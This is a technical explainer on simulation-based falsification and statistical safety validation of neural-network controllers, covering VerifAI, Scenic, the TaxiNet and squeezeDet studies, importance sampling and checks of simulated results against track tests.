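Searching a whole system for failures requires a simulator, a description of the situations to try, a way to choose among them and a score for each run. VerifAI connects these parts, so an engineer can find failures, look for their causes and generate new training images with one setup. It treats the simulator as a black box and does not use the network's weights.

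### Setting up a run

Each simulation takes one pass through these parts, from top to bottom:

| Part | What the user supplies | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Feature space | A range or list of values for each feature, or a Scenic program | The permitted values, to the sampler |
| Sampler | A choice of method and its settings | One set of feature values, to the simulator |
| Simulator | The simulator, the program with its network, a model of the plant, and code that connects them to VerifAI | The recorded run, to the monitor |
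| Monitor | An MTL formula or a Python function | A score, to the error table and, with some samplers, back to the sampler |
| Error table | Nothing, or a choice of analysis | The feature values of failed runs, to the user or the sampler |

VerifAI and the simulator are separate programs that exchange data over a network connection. Interfaces exist for the robot simulator Webots, the driving simulator CARLA and the flight simulator X-Plane, among others. The user has to write an interface for any simulator that doesn't have one.

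The user also has to connect the system under test, and ScenicRules' *Falsification of Driving Systems* explains how to do this for a driving program. The user wraps the program in a function that returns the throttle, brake and steering for the next time step. They then define a car that holds this function, an action that applies its output, and a behaviour that repeats the action. Most programs also need extra code to pass them the car's current state.

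Passive samplers, such as uniform random and Halton sampling, do not use a monitor's scores, so they can run without one. Active samplers, such as the cross-entropy method and Bayesian optimisation, need a monitor. A Scenic program can combine the two types, for example by drawing the colours of two cars at random and using Bayesian optimisation to choose the distance between them.

The example in VerifAI's *Basic Usage* runs 1,000 simulations, counts any score below 0.5 as a violation, and saves only the violating runs. Copying the last two settings can cause problems. If the score is a robustness value, a threshold of 0.5 also counts near misses as violations. Without the successful runs, users cannot check later whether a feature is more common in failures than in successes.

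### Six uses

In the paper that introduced the toolkit, Dreossi and colleagues list six uses:

- **Falsification** searches for runs that violate the requirement.
- **Fuzz testing** runs random variations of a scenario without steering towards failures.
- **Data augmentation** turns failures into new images for training or testing.
- **Error-table analysis** looks for features that failed runs have in common.
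- **Hyperparameter synthesis** searches for training settings that produce a working network.
- **Model-parameter synthesis** searches for parameter values with which the system meets its requirement.

The last two look for successes, which the same search can find if the user reverses the sign of the score. In one example, a network had to learn to drive an underpowered car up a steep hill by building momentum. The researchers reversed the sign, so each "counterexample" was a combination of training algorithm and training-set size that worked.

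The project is still active. PyPI, the Python package index, dates Scenic's latest release to 7 May 2026 and VerifAI's to 8 May. In 2019, the developers planned to add symbolic methods, which reason about a system without running it, but VerifAI's documentation still describes the toolkit as simulation guided by formal models.

An engineer who repeats an older study should check the software versions, because the same scenario can produce different scenes in newer releases. For example, according to its release notes, Scenic 3.0 no longer requires objects to be visible from the ego car by default.

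### Traffic cones and a balancing pole

In the first published study, a simulated car had to drive around a broken-down car and some traffic cones. Ordinary image-processing code kept the car in its lane, and a neural network estimated the distance to the cones. When the estimate fell below 15 metres, the car changed lanes. It was required to keep a minimum distance from the cones and not to overshoot the lane change.

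The search found a scene in which the broken-down car was orange and the network detected it instead of the cones. The program therefore began the lane change too early and completed only part of it, and the car it controlled crashed. Dreossi and colleagues attribute the error to the orange car. They do not report rerunning the scene with a car of a different colour, which would have tested this explanation. They also say that active samplers find such scenes efficiently, but give no counts or comparison with random sampling.

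The second study tested a network that balances a pole on a moving cart. The network appeared robust after 100,000 training episodes. The researchers varied the cart's starting position and rotation and the pole's mass and length, and the network failed in 38 of 1,000 simulations. A run counted as a failure if the pole tilted too far or the cart moved too far. VerifAI's documentation gives the training limits as 12 degrees for the pole and 2.4 metres for the cart. The limits in the test were looser by 0.01 radians (about 0.6 degrees) and 0.1 metres.

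Finding 38 failures in 1,000 does not mean that the system fails 3.8% of the time. The paper's text says that the reward function guided the sampling. If so, the search was aimed at failures and the share is probably too high. But the figure's caption says that the settings were random. Even then, the share would apply only to the chosen ranges, and real carts and poles may not be spread evenly over them.

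### Reading the error table

Each row of the error table is a failed run, and each column is a feature. VerifAI applies principal component analysis to ordered features, such as brightness, to find the direction in which the failed runs vary most. For unordered features, such as the car model, it finds the combinations that occur most often.

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, tested both on squeezeDet, a network that draws boxes around cars in an image. Their generator pasted up to three cars onto pictures of roads, using 36 car models and 35 roads. They counted an image as misclassified if precision (the share of reported cars that are in the image) or recall (the share of cars in the image that the network reports) was below 75%.

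Among 500 misclassified images, 13 showed a forest road with one white car seen from behind and the other cars facing the camera. The researchers concluded that the network does not detect white cars driving away on forest roads. However, these 13 images are only 2.6% of the failures, and the researchers do not report how often the generator produced this combination in images that the network classified correctly.

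Principal component analysis is also easy to misread. Suppose a network fails only on dark images. Brightness then hardly varies among the failures, so it gets a small weight even though it is the cause. Dreossi and colleagues correctly take a small weight as a sign that the network is sensitive to a feature when they define the method. But in their experiments they call the network sensitive to the first car's sideways position because its weight is large (0.74). Plotting failures and successes together avoids this confusion.

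The table can still speed up the search. When the researchers restricted the sampler to the patterns they had found, 10,000 attempts produced 329 misclassified images. Uniform random sampling produced 103 and Halton sampling 287, so Halton sampling achieved most of the improvement without the table.

### Retraining on counterexamples

An engineer can add the misclassified images to the training set and retrain the network. The image generator supplies the correct labels, as in the braking experiment. The VerifAI tutorial gives three ways to choose the images: at random from the error table, by similarity to one another, or by generating new ones from the principal component analysis.

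Dreossi and colleagues trained squeezeDet on 1,500 generated images. Its precision and recall were both about 98% on 750 other images from the same generator. They then collected 1,500 counterexamples with each of four sampling methods, added half of each set to the training set and kept the other half for testing. The table shows results on a mixture of the held-out counterexamples.

| Images added to the training set | Precision | Recall |
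|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 76% |
| Cropped, flipped and blurred copies | 70% | 81% |
| Counterexamples, random sampling | 77% | 88% |
| Counterexamples, random but kept apart | 77% | 88% |
| Counterexamples, Halton sampling | 80% | 88% |
| Counterexamples, cross-entropy sampling | 78% | 79% |

Counterexamples helped more than altered copies of existing images. But the test images were ones the original network had got wrong, so it was bound to score badly on them, and almost any other network would do better. The experiment also lacks a comparison with 750 new, ordinary images, which might have produced part of the same gain. In a related experiment, the best network after three rounds of retraining gained only a little over one percentage point in both precision and recall on the ordinary test images.

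Keeping half of the counterexamples for testing is essential, because a network tested on the images it was retrained on can pass by memorising them. Even testing on held-out images only shows whether the network has learned to handle the kinds of failure the earlier search found. The researchers demonstrated this by repeating the cycle three times, with a fresh search each time. The table gives precision and recall for the best network from each cycle.

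| Network | First search | Second search | Third search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70%, 80% | | |
| Retrained once | 82%, 92% | 59%, 84% | |
| Retrained twice | 86%, 93% | 82%, 92% | 53%, 70% |
| Retrained three times | 84%, 91% | 81%, 90% | 88%, 95% |

After each retraining, the network did much better on the failures already found, but the next search found new ones. Testing only on the old failures would have missed these. Finding failures took longer each time, about 6, 14 and 26 hours, and the researchers stopped a fourth search after more than 50. They regard this as informal evidence that the network improved, though it applies only to images from this generator.

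### Finding and repairing failures in TaxiNet

The most complete study of VerifAI is *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020). It concerns TaxiNet, the experimental Boeing system described earlier, which steers an aircraft using a neural network's estimates of its position and heading. Boeing initially did not tell the Berkeley researchers which images it had used to train the network, so they did not know where to expect failures.

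Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Many of the tests started it up to 8 metres away, so the researchers used a weaker requirement for these:

eventually[0,10] always (distance from the centreline ≤ 1.5).

The aircraft had 10 seconds to reach the centreline and then had to stay near it for the rest of the 30-second run. A Scenic program varied the starting position, heading, time of day, clouds and rain. In more than 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met the requirement 55% of the time, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1% of runs.

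To find the causes, the researchers plotted the robustness value against each feature. TaxiNet did badly in the early morning, when the light was dim. The plane also veered off the runway when it started about 1,350 to 1,500 metres along, where another runway crosses and interrupts the markings.

A third pattern was harder to explain: on clear afternoons, performance rose and fell sharply with the time of day, although the images were bright. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and then moves across it. They ran a new clear-sky scenario that varied only the time, once with the simulator's shadows on and once with them off. Without shadows, the fluctuations disappeared. This is much stronger evidence of a cause than a pattern in an error table, because only the shadows differed between the two sets of runs.

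They also replaced the network's estimates with the aircraft's true position and heading and repeated the failed runs. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so the steering controller had not caused these failures.

The researchers then trained new networks on the same number of images as the original network. They generated two training sets with the general Scenic program, one by random sampling and one by Halton sampling. For a third set, they changed the program to raise the share of images from the start of the runway and the area around the intersection from 40% to 85%.

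| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| General scenario, random sampling | 82% | 3.9% |
| General scenario, Halton sampling | 83% | 0.6% |
| Emphasis on the start and the intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

Training on the general scenario removed the dependence on time and clouds but not the failures at the intersection. The third network rarely left the runway there, but it typically strayed several metres from the centreline. It also did worse than the other two new networks along the rest of the runway. Fremont and colleagues say that a 14% failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, and that TaxiNet is a prototype not meant for deployment.

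The improvement from 55% to 82% may also overstate how much better the network became. The new training images came from the same Scenic program as the test runs, on the same runway in the same simulator. The original network did not have this advantage. The study includes no tests on a different runway, which would show how much of the gain carries over.

VerifAI could also find the weak spots automatically. Over about 1,200 runs of the first retrained network, the cross-entropy sampler put 79% of the probability on starts between 1,400 and 1,600 metres, compared with 10% in the general scenario. However, training on what it found did not help. The researchers continued training the network that scored 82%, adding 20% more images. With general images it reached 85%, with images from the learned failure distribution it stayed at 82%, and with images of the intersection alone it fell to 73%.

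Unlike the squeezeDet study, this experiment also tested training on ordinary new images, which worked better than training on failure images. The two studies concern different tasks, and a different proportion of failure images might have worked better. Still, an engineer should train a second network on the same number of ordinary images before crediting the counterexamples with an improvement.

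### Parallel runs and ranked requirements

A simulation in CARLA can take a minute or more, so the simulator usually limits the speed of the search. *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes an extension to the toolkit that runs several simulators at once. In 30-minute tests on each of seven driving scenarios, VerifAI completed 2.7 to 5.0 times as many runs with five simulators as with one. The speed-up varied partly because some scenarios end a run early under certain conditions.

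They also added rulebooks, which rank requirements by importance. A rulebook is a graph with an arrow from each requirement to any that matter less. One run counts as worse than another if, wherever the other run has the lower robustness value, the first has a lower value on some more important requirement. For example:

| Run | Margin on "no collision" | Margin on "stay in lane" |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 0.5 |
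| B | 2 | −0.5 |

If avoiding a collision ranks above staying in lane, run A is worse. If the rulebook does not rank the two, neither run is worse and the sampler keeps both. This avoids the scale problem described earlier because it never compares a margin in metres with one in km/h. The user writes the graph in Python, as VerifAI's *Multi-Objective Falsification* explains.

To search with a rulebook, the researchers wrote a bandit sampler, named after the problem of choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. It divides each feature's range into equal buckets and picks the bucket with the highest value of

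share of failures + √(2 ln *t* / *n*),

where *t* is the number of runs so far and *n* the number in that bucket. The second term is large for buckets that the sampler has rarely tried. Suppose that after 100 runs, bucket A has 20 failures in 50 runs and bucket B has none in 5. Their values are 0.40 + 0.43 = 0.83 and 0 + 1.36 = 1.36, so the sampler tries B. If B still has no failures after 20 runs, its value is about 0.69 and the sampler returns to A. A weakness is that it chooses the bucket for each feature separately, so it may be slow to find failures that require a particular combination.

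The researchers tested it at a crossroads where a car had to stay at least 5 metres from each of five others. With a ranking, the sampler found a run that broke all five requirements when it used parallel simulation, and one that broke four when it didn't. Without a ranking, it found runs that broke four with parallel simulation and three without. When the researchers combined the five requirements into one that failed only if all five did, the cross-entropy sampler found no run that broke it. That comparison changes the sampler as well as the requirement, so it doesn't show how much the rulebook contributed.

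### ScenicRules

*ScenicRules* builds on this work and provides a ready-made test for driving systems. Its 19 rules are in seven groups, which range from collision avoidance to passenger comfort. Users can reorder the groups, for example to let an ambulance put progress ahead of staying on the correct side of the road.

Each rule has a weight of 2^*m*, where *m* is the number of rules ranked below it. In an example with four rules, the weights are 8, 4, 1 and 1. A run that breaks the first rule and one of the last two has an error value of 9, or 0.64 after dividing by the total weight of 14. Breaking the top rule always counts for more than breaking all the others together, whose weights add up to 6 in this example.

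The researchers checked the rules against human judgement in 92 situations where people had compared possible manoeuvres. The rules agreed with the majority preference about 81% of the time, a little below the 84% for a typical individual. The exact wording of the rules also mattered, as 69 preferences changed when the rule about the correct side of the road used only the centre of the car instead of its whole outline.

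The benchmark has 200 common scenarios, chosen to cover many combinations of manoeuvres and positions, and 27 near-accident scenarios based on Californian collision reports. The researchers tested a rule-based planner that follows a given path and a network trained by reinforcement learning. They used the bandit sampler to choose 30 variations of each scenario. Each cell in the table gives the share of runs that broke at least one rule, followed by the average error value.

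| Scenarios | Rule-based planner | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | 76.6%, 0.127 | 96.9%, 0.134 |
| Common, with pedestrians | 86.4%, 0.124 | 97.7%, 0.161 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | 99.3%, 0.470 | 96.5%, 0.252 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | 98.0%, 0.265 | 92.7%, 0.105 |

The percentages count runs that broke any rule, including those on lane position and comfort, and the sampler searched for violations, so they are not crash rates. The error values are more informative. They show that the two systems were similar in common situations, but that the planner's violations were about twice as serious in near-accidents.

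The system under test also failed in different ways in the same scenario, where an oncoming car turned left across its path. In one run, it hit the car. In another, it swerved to avoid the collision and left the drivable part of the road. The second run would have passed a requirement that covered only collisions. Both systems are fairly simple, and the researchers leave tests of more advanced ones to future work.

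### What a run returns

VerifAI returns counterexamples, the other situations it tried with their scores if the user saves them, and the error table. Engineers can replay the counterexamples, and Scenic 3 can store whole simulations for this purpose. None of this output is a proof. Two tools from earlier sections return something different:

| Tool | What it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
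| VerifAI | A simulator and a monitor | Counterexamples, scored samples and an error table |
| Ψ-TaLiRo with Part-X | A simulator and a temporal-logic requirement | Counterexamples and estimated bounds on the share of inputs that fail |
| CORA | The plant's equations and the network's weights | A proof for a set of starting states, a violation, or no answer |

CORA could not analyse all of TaxiNet, because nobody has equations for the images its camera records. But the steering controller has only a few numerical inputs, so an engineer could try to prove that it keeps the aircraft near the centreline whenever the network's estimates are accurate to within some margin. VerifAI could then search for conditions in which the network's error exceeds that margin.

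## What to conclude when the search finds no failure

Suppose an engineer searches a simulator for conditions in which TaxiNet's error exceeds the permitted margin and finds none. However long the search runs, this doesn't prove that the error always stays within the margin in the simulator, because the search tests finitely many points and the error could exceed the margin at others. But if the engineer drew the runs at random, the result gives a statistical upper bound on how often failures occur.

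### The zero-failure bound

Let *p* be the probability that a random run fails. The chance that *n* independent runs all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is about 3/*n*.

After 1,000 runs without a failure, the bound is 0.3%. To lower it to one in a million, the engineer needs about 3 million failure-free runs, which would take almost six years on one computer at a minute per run.

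The formula requires independent random runs of an unchanged system. It doesn't apply to Halton samples, which follow a fixed pattern, or to 1,000 moments from the same run. If a run fails and the engineer repairs the program, the count starts again from zero.

*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) gives bounds of this kind for neural networks that control a cart-pole and a quadrotor. A violation probability of "0%" in its tables means at most 1% with 99% confidence. By the formula above, 459 runs without a failure are enough for that claim.

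When a run fails, engineers need to retrain the network and restart the check, but each new attempt gives an unsafe controller another chance to pass by luck. If an unsafe controller has a 1% chance of passing each check, the probability that at least one passes in 20 attempts can reach 18%. Engineers can keep the total probability at or below 1% by limiting the number of attempts in advance and dividing the 1% among them.

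### Intervals for an observed failure rate

If some runs fail, the engineer can calculate an interval for the failure probability. In the cart-pole study described earlier, 38 of 1,000 runs failed. If those runs were random, a standard formula (Wilson's) gives a 95% interval of about 2.8% to 5.2%.

The interval doesn't hold if the search was guided, though the VerifAI paper is inconsistent on this point, as noted earlier. The 3/*n* bound doesn't hold either, because a guided search may find no failures simply by settling in a harmless region. Lipkis and Agogino (2023) also warn in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* that probabilities may be misleading if sampling is accelerated.

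### Why road testing is not enough

The same arithmetic shows why developers need simulation. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies it to miles driven instead of simulated runs. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

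That is the best case, because it assumes no deaths. To estimate a death rate of this size to within 20%, the fleet would have to be involved in about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Less serious events take fewer miles to measure. About 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to test the cars against the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. These calculations also assume that the cars don't change, but developers keep updating their software.

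A December 2025 message on a system-safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, argues that it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to engineers' existing confidence. Suppose earlier evidence gives a 90% chance that a car causes 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles and a 10% chance that it causes 10. After 20 million miles without a death, the chance of the higher rate falls from 10% to 1.6%. This approach needs far fewer miles, but the answer depends on the 90% estimate, which has to come from other evidence, such as simulation.

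### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous situations common in the simulated runs and then corrects for having done so. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of situation *x* in the scenario distribution and *q*(*x*) its probability in the altered distribution. Each failed run counts with the weight *w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), and the estimate is

P_fail ≈ (sum of the weights of the failed runs) / *n*.

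For example, suppose another driver cuts in sharply in one run in 1,000. The car under test crashes in 20% of these runs and never in the others, so the true crash probability is 0.02%. The engineer alters the distribution so that half of the runs contain a cut-in:

| | Original distribution | Altered distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a cut-in | 0.1% | 50% |
| Weight of a run with a cut-in | 1 | 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 |
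| Weight of any other run | 1 | 0.999/0.5 = 1.998 |
| Expected crashes in 1,000 runs | 0.2 | 100 |

With 100 crashes, the estimate is 100 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0002, or 0.02%. Its standard error is about a tenth of its value. Plain random sampling would need about 555,000 runs to be as precise.

### How the estimate can come out too low

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, state that for an estimate to be unbiased, the altered distribution must give a nonzero probability to every situation that can occur and lead to a crash. An estimate that meets this condition can still be too low most of the time.

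Suppose low sun also causes a crash in one of every 5,000 runs without a cut-in. The true crash probability is then about 0.04%. The altered sample has only about 500 runs without a cut-in, so it has a 90% chance of containing no such crash. The engineer would then report 0.02%, half the true value, with the same small standard error. If one such crash does occur, its weight of 1.998 raises the estimate to about 0.22%, more than five times the true value. The estimate is correct only on average over many repetitions, and most engineers run the experiment once.

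Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive an upper bound that allows for crashes the sample has missed. The usual formulas for counting failures don't apply to weighted runs. They therefore draw a fraction α of the runs from a distribution aimed at failures and the rest from the original one, which keeps every weight at or below W = 1/(1 − α). With probability at least 1 − β,

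P_fail ≤ Z + √(2*V* ln(2/β)/*n*) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(*n* − 1)),

where *Z* is the estimate and *V* the variance of the weighted results.

In the original cut-in example, with 1,000 runs and β = 0.05, the three terms are about 0.02%, 0.005% and 1.72%. The bound is therefore about 1.7%, much weaker than the 0.3% that 1,000 plain runs would give if none failed. The last term dominates because it allows for a rare crash with a large weight, such as the one caused by low sun. It shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, so the bound becomes tighter than the one from plain sampling at around half a million runs. Dietrich and colleagues found in a cruise control experiment that their bound approached the true failure probability faster than a standard binomial bound.

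Systems with several kinds of failure need an altered distribution that covers all of them. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) combines several simple distributions and tests the mixture on an aircraft's ground-collision avoidance system, among other tasks. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) trains a generative model that moves step by step towards the failures. Both methods can represent several kinds of failure, but they still have to find an example of each.

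### Splitting a rare failure into stages

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. To estimate how often a car hits an obstacle, an engineer could proceed as follows:

1. Simulate 1,000 runs and save the state of each run when the car first comes within 10 metres of the obstacle. Suppose 100 runs get that close.
2. Start 1,000 new runs from the saved states, with new random disturbances, and count how many come within 5 metres.
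3. Repeat with smaller distances until the last stage counts collisions.
4. Multiply the shares from all the stages.

With six stages and a tenth of the runs passing each one, 6,000 runs give an estimate of 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The simulator must be able to save and restore its state, and something random must happen after each restart, or the copies would all behave the same way.

The estimate can be too low if some failures don't develop gradually. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a lorry may be 40 metres from the car's path at one moment and in front of the car the next. This rare event would have to occur in the first stage, because later stages only continue runs that were already close to failure. It is also a warning sign if few runs survive an early stage, because all later runs descend from them and may share one cause of failure.

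### Traffic that learns to cause crashes

A run's weight is the product of one ratio for each time step. Over 100 steps, ratios of 1.1 multiply to almost 14,000, while ratios of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003. A few runs can therefore dominate the estimate.

Feng and colleagues reduced this problem by altering the traffic only at selected moments. The surrounding cars normally drive as they do in recorded data. In a critical situation, a neural network sets the probability that the most critical car makes an adversarial move, such as cutting in. The ratio is exactly 1 at all other steps. They trained the network only on critical moments, which removed more than 99% of the time steps from the training data.

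On a simulated two-lane highway, the altered traffic made the test car crash in 0.32% of runs, about 20,000 times as often as ordinary traffic did. After weighting, the estimated crash rate agreed with the rate from ordinary traffic. Estimating the rate to within 30% took an average of 91,000 runs with altered traffic, instead of 190 million with ordinary traffic. The agreement is approximate because the ordinary-traffic rate came from 234 million runs, which at the reported rate contained only about 37 crashes.

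They also tested a real car among simulated vehicles on two tracks. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 and 117 tests, and they calculate that ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million.

Another version of the method trained on runs that the network itself had generated. Its final estimate was below the true crash rate, even though the number of crashes rose during training. A high number of simulated crashes therefore doesn't show that the traffic covers every important way of crashing.

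Liu and Feng (2024) write in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that importance sampling may be very inefficient for complex scenarios, and that many existing methods are limited to short scenes with few moving objects. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* addresses longer runs by letting the distribution it samples from depend on the current state. It reports more accurate estimates than both plain sampling and earlier importance sampling on four systems.

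### Coverage

Coverage measures show how much of the scenario space the runs have reached, without estimating a probability. Suppose a scenario has ten features and the engineer divides each range into ten equal parts. After 1,000 random runs:

| Combinations of | Number of combinations | Expected share covered |
|---|---|---|
| Two features | 4,500 | Almost 100% |
| Three features | 120,000 | 63% |
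| All ten features | 10 billion | At most 0.00001% |

An engineer could thus report nearly complete coverage of pairs even though almost all of the full space is untested. The result is reassuring only if failures depend on at most two features and fill most of a part. The tests could miss a failure that occurs in a narrow band of speeds within one part.

Coverage can become a proof if the engineer knows a limit on how fast the robustness value can change. If it changes by at most 3 metres for each metre per second of speed, a run with a margin of 2 metres also shows that speeds within 0.6 metres per second of the tested speed are safe, if nothing else changes. Such a limit is hard to establish when the program calls a neural network. In the emergency-braking study, moving the other car sideways in the picture was enough to turn a safe run into a crash.

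### Surrogates and conformal prediction

A surrogate model can predict which untested inputs would fail. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) fits such a model and uses it to estimate the failure probability. The estimate depends on the model being right between the tested points, and it will be too low if the model smooths over a small region of failures. Part-X's upper bound of zero, described earlier, was a surrogate-based figure that was too low.

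Dietrich and colleagues also fit a Gaussian process, but they use it only to decide where to sample. If the Gaussian process is wrong, the bound is looser but still valid, because it is based on simulated runs and known weights.

Conformal prediction makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution of robustness values. Suppose an engineer simulates 999 random runs and notes the lowest value. One more run from the same distribution is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000, so the chance that it scores below the other 999 is at most 1 in 1,000. This assumes that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The assumption fails if, for example, the new run comes from a different city or a later version of the software.

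If all 999 values are positive, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence that this particular system fails at most about 0.3% of the time. The 0.1% guarantee does not bound this system's failure rate, because it is an average over all the sets of 999 runs that the engineer might have drawn, including those that contain failures.

Conformal methods can also set the threshold for a warning in a moving vehicle, as in *Vehicle-Conditional Split-Conformal Calibration for Risk-Budgeted Sub-Second Proxy-Triggered Vehicle Instability Warnings*. The study presents its calibrated warning as a supplement to system-level assurance, not a replacement.

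### The distribution behind the number

These probabilities hold only for the distribution of scenarios used in the runs. In the original cut-in example, the same car has a crash probability of 0.02% if drivers cut in once in 1,000 runs and 0.04% if they do so once in 500. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* gives the example of a roundabout where the simulated distances between vehicles differ from the real ones, so the simulation underestimates the crash rate. Errors in the simulator's physics or images are a separate problem.

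The distribution may also leave out whole kinds of variation. Feng and colleagues cite a six-layer model of driving scenarios, but their study mainly covers two layers, moving objects and road geometry. Weather belongs to another layer, so their reported crash rates do not account for it.

Curcio and colleagues use a distribution of starting states drawn uniformly from a chosen region, with or without added noise. Their quadrotor controllers from the first stage of training passed the check for a small region, but none completed a course of waypoints in a more detailed simulator.

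An engineer who has saved the random runs can sometimes correct the distribution without simulating again. If new traffic data show that cut-ins are twice as common as assumed, the engineer can give runs with a cut-in twice the weight, reduce the weight of the others slightly, and recompute the estimate. This works only for situations that the saved runs contain, so reweighting dry-weather runs can't produce an estimate for snow.

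## Checking simulated results against the world

Counterexamples and failure rates from a simulator describe the simulated system. To make a claim about the real one, engineers need to know how often a simulated result would also hold on the road. The most direct way to find out is to choose situations in simulation and repeat them with a real car.

### From the simulator to the test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) checked simulated results against real driving at GoMentum Station, a closed test site in California. Their car ran Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving program that uses neural networks to find obstacles in lidar data (distances measured with laser pulses). They built a digital copy of the site for the LGSVL simulator.

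In one scenario, a car turns right while a pedestrian crosses the road, hesitates partway and walks on. A Scenic program varied how long the pedestrian waits before starting (7 to 15 seconds), how far they walk before hesitating (4 to 7 metres) and how long they hesitate (1 to 3 seconds). The centre of the car had to stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian. VerifAI ran 1,294 simulations, and 2% violated this requirement.

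The researchers plotted the results and picked seven cases to run on the track. Two cases (F1 and F2) had failed in simulation. Three (M1 to M3) had passed but lay close to failures in the parameter space, and two (S1 and S2) had passed and lay among other passes. On the track, a motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road.

| Case | Smallest distance in simulation (m) | Smallest distance in each track run (m) | Unsafe track runs |
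|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

Of the eight runs that repeated a simulated failure, five (62.5%) were unsafe on the track, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs that repeated a simulated pass, 14 (93.3%) were safe. Because there were so few runs, the 95% Wilson intervals are wide, at about 31% to 86% for the unsafe rate and 70% to 99% for the safe rate. They are probably still too narrow, because runs of the same case are not independent. The percentages also cover only seven hand-picked cases, not the whole scenario.

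The study is better evidence that simulation saves track time. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half a day to do about 25 runs. If randomly chosen track runs failed 2% of the time, as they did in the simulator, 23 runs would have only a 37% chance of including a failure.

A large margin in simulation did not reliably indicate safety. M3 passed in simulation by a larger margin than S1, yet it produced a near miss on the track. M3 differed in that small changes to its parameters led to failures. An engineer choosing cases for the track should therefore look at runs with similar parameters as well as each run's own robustness value.

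### Why some verdicts did not carry over

Part of the mismatch came from the track equipment. The platform could not start the dummy automatically, so someone started a timer when the car began moving and triggered the platform by hand. Errors in the car's GPS position could also shift its starting point. Other possible causes include the simulator's sparser lidar data and simplified physics, and the different computers that ran Apollo.

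To separate these causes, Fremont and colleagues took four track runs with accurate GPS records, extracted the actual timings, and simulated each run five times with those timings. The simulated car still turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope correctly.

The Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst mismatch between two runs in position or time, averaged 5 to 11 (in metres or seconds) between the track and the simulator, compared with 1 to 4 between simulations of the same run. If the distance between track and simulator were small enough, a temporal-logic result from the simulator would carry over to the track. But the largest margin among the seven simulated cases was 3.45 metres, less than the smallest track-to-simulator average.

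The researchers also replayed the six unsafe track runs to look for causes. They attributed four to planning, because Apollo kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and going first. In another, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The run that ended in the collision was the only perception failure, in which Apollo lost track of the pedestrian for at least a second.

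### The same test in two simulators

Track tests are too slow to check thousands of simulated results, so researchers also compare simulators with each other. If two simulators disagree on whether the car passes a test, at least one of them has mispredicted the real car's result, though they can both be wrong even when they agree.

Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, ran 592 scenarios in both a detailed simulator and a simple one. The simple simulators model the car's motion more crudely, and the one for the driving program Autoware Mini also supplies the true positions of obstacles, which rules out errors in perceiving them. The detailed and simple simulators gave the same verdict in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX, a motion planner.

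Those figures make the agreement look better than it is, because nearly all the matches were passes. Both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios. When at least one reported a failure, both did in only about 4% of cases for Autoware Mini and 7% for FrenetiX. According to the paper's text, the simple simulators mostly missed failures, but its precision and recall figures imply that they more often reported failures that the detailed ones did not.

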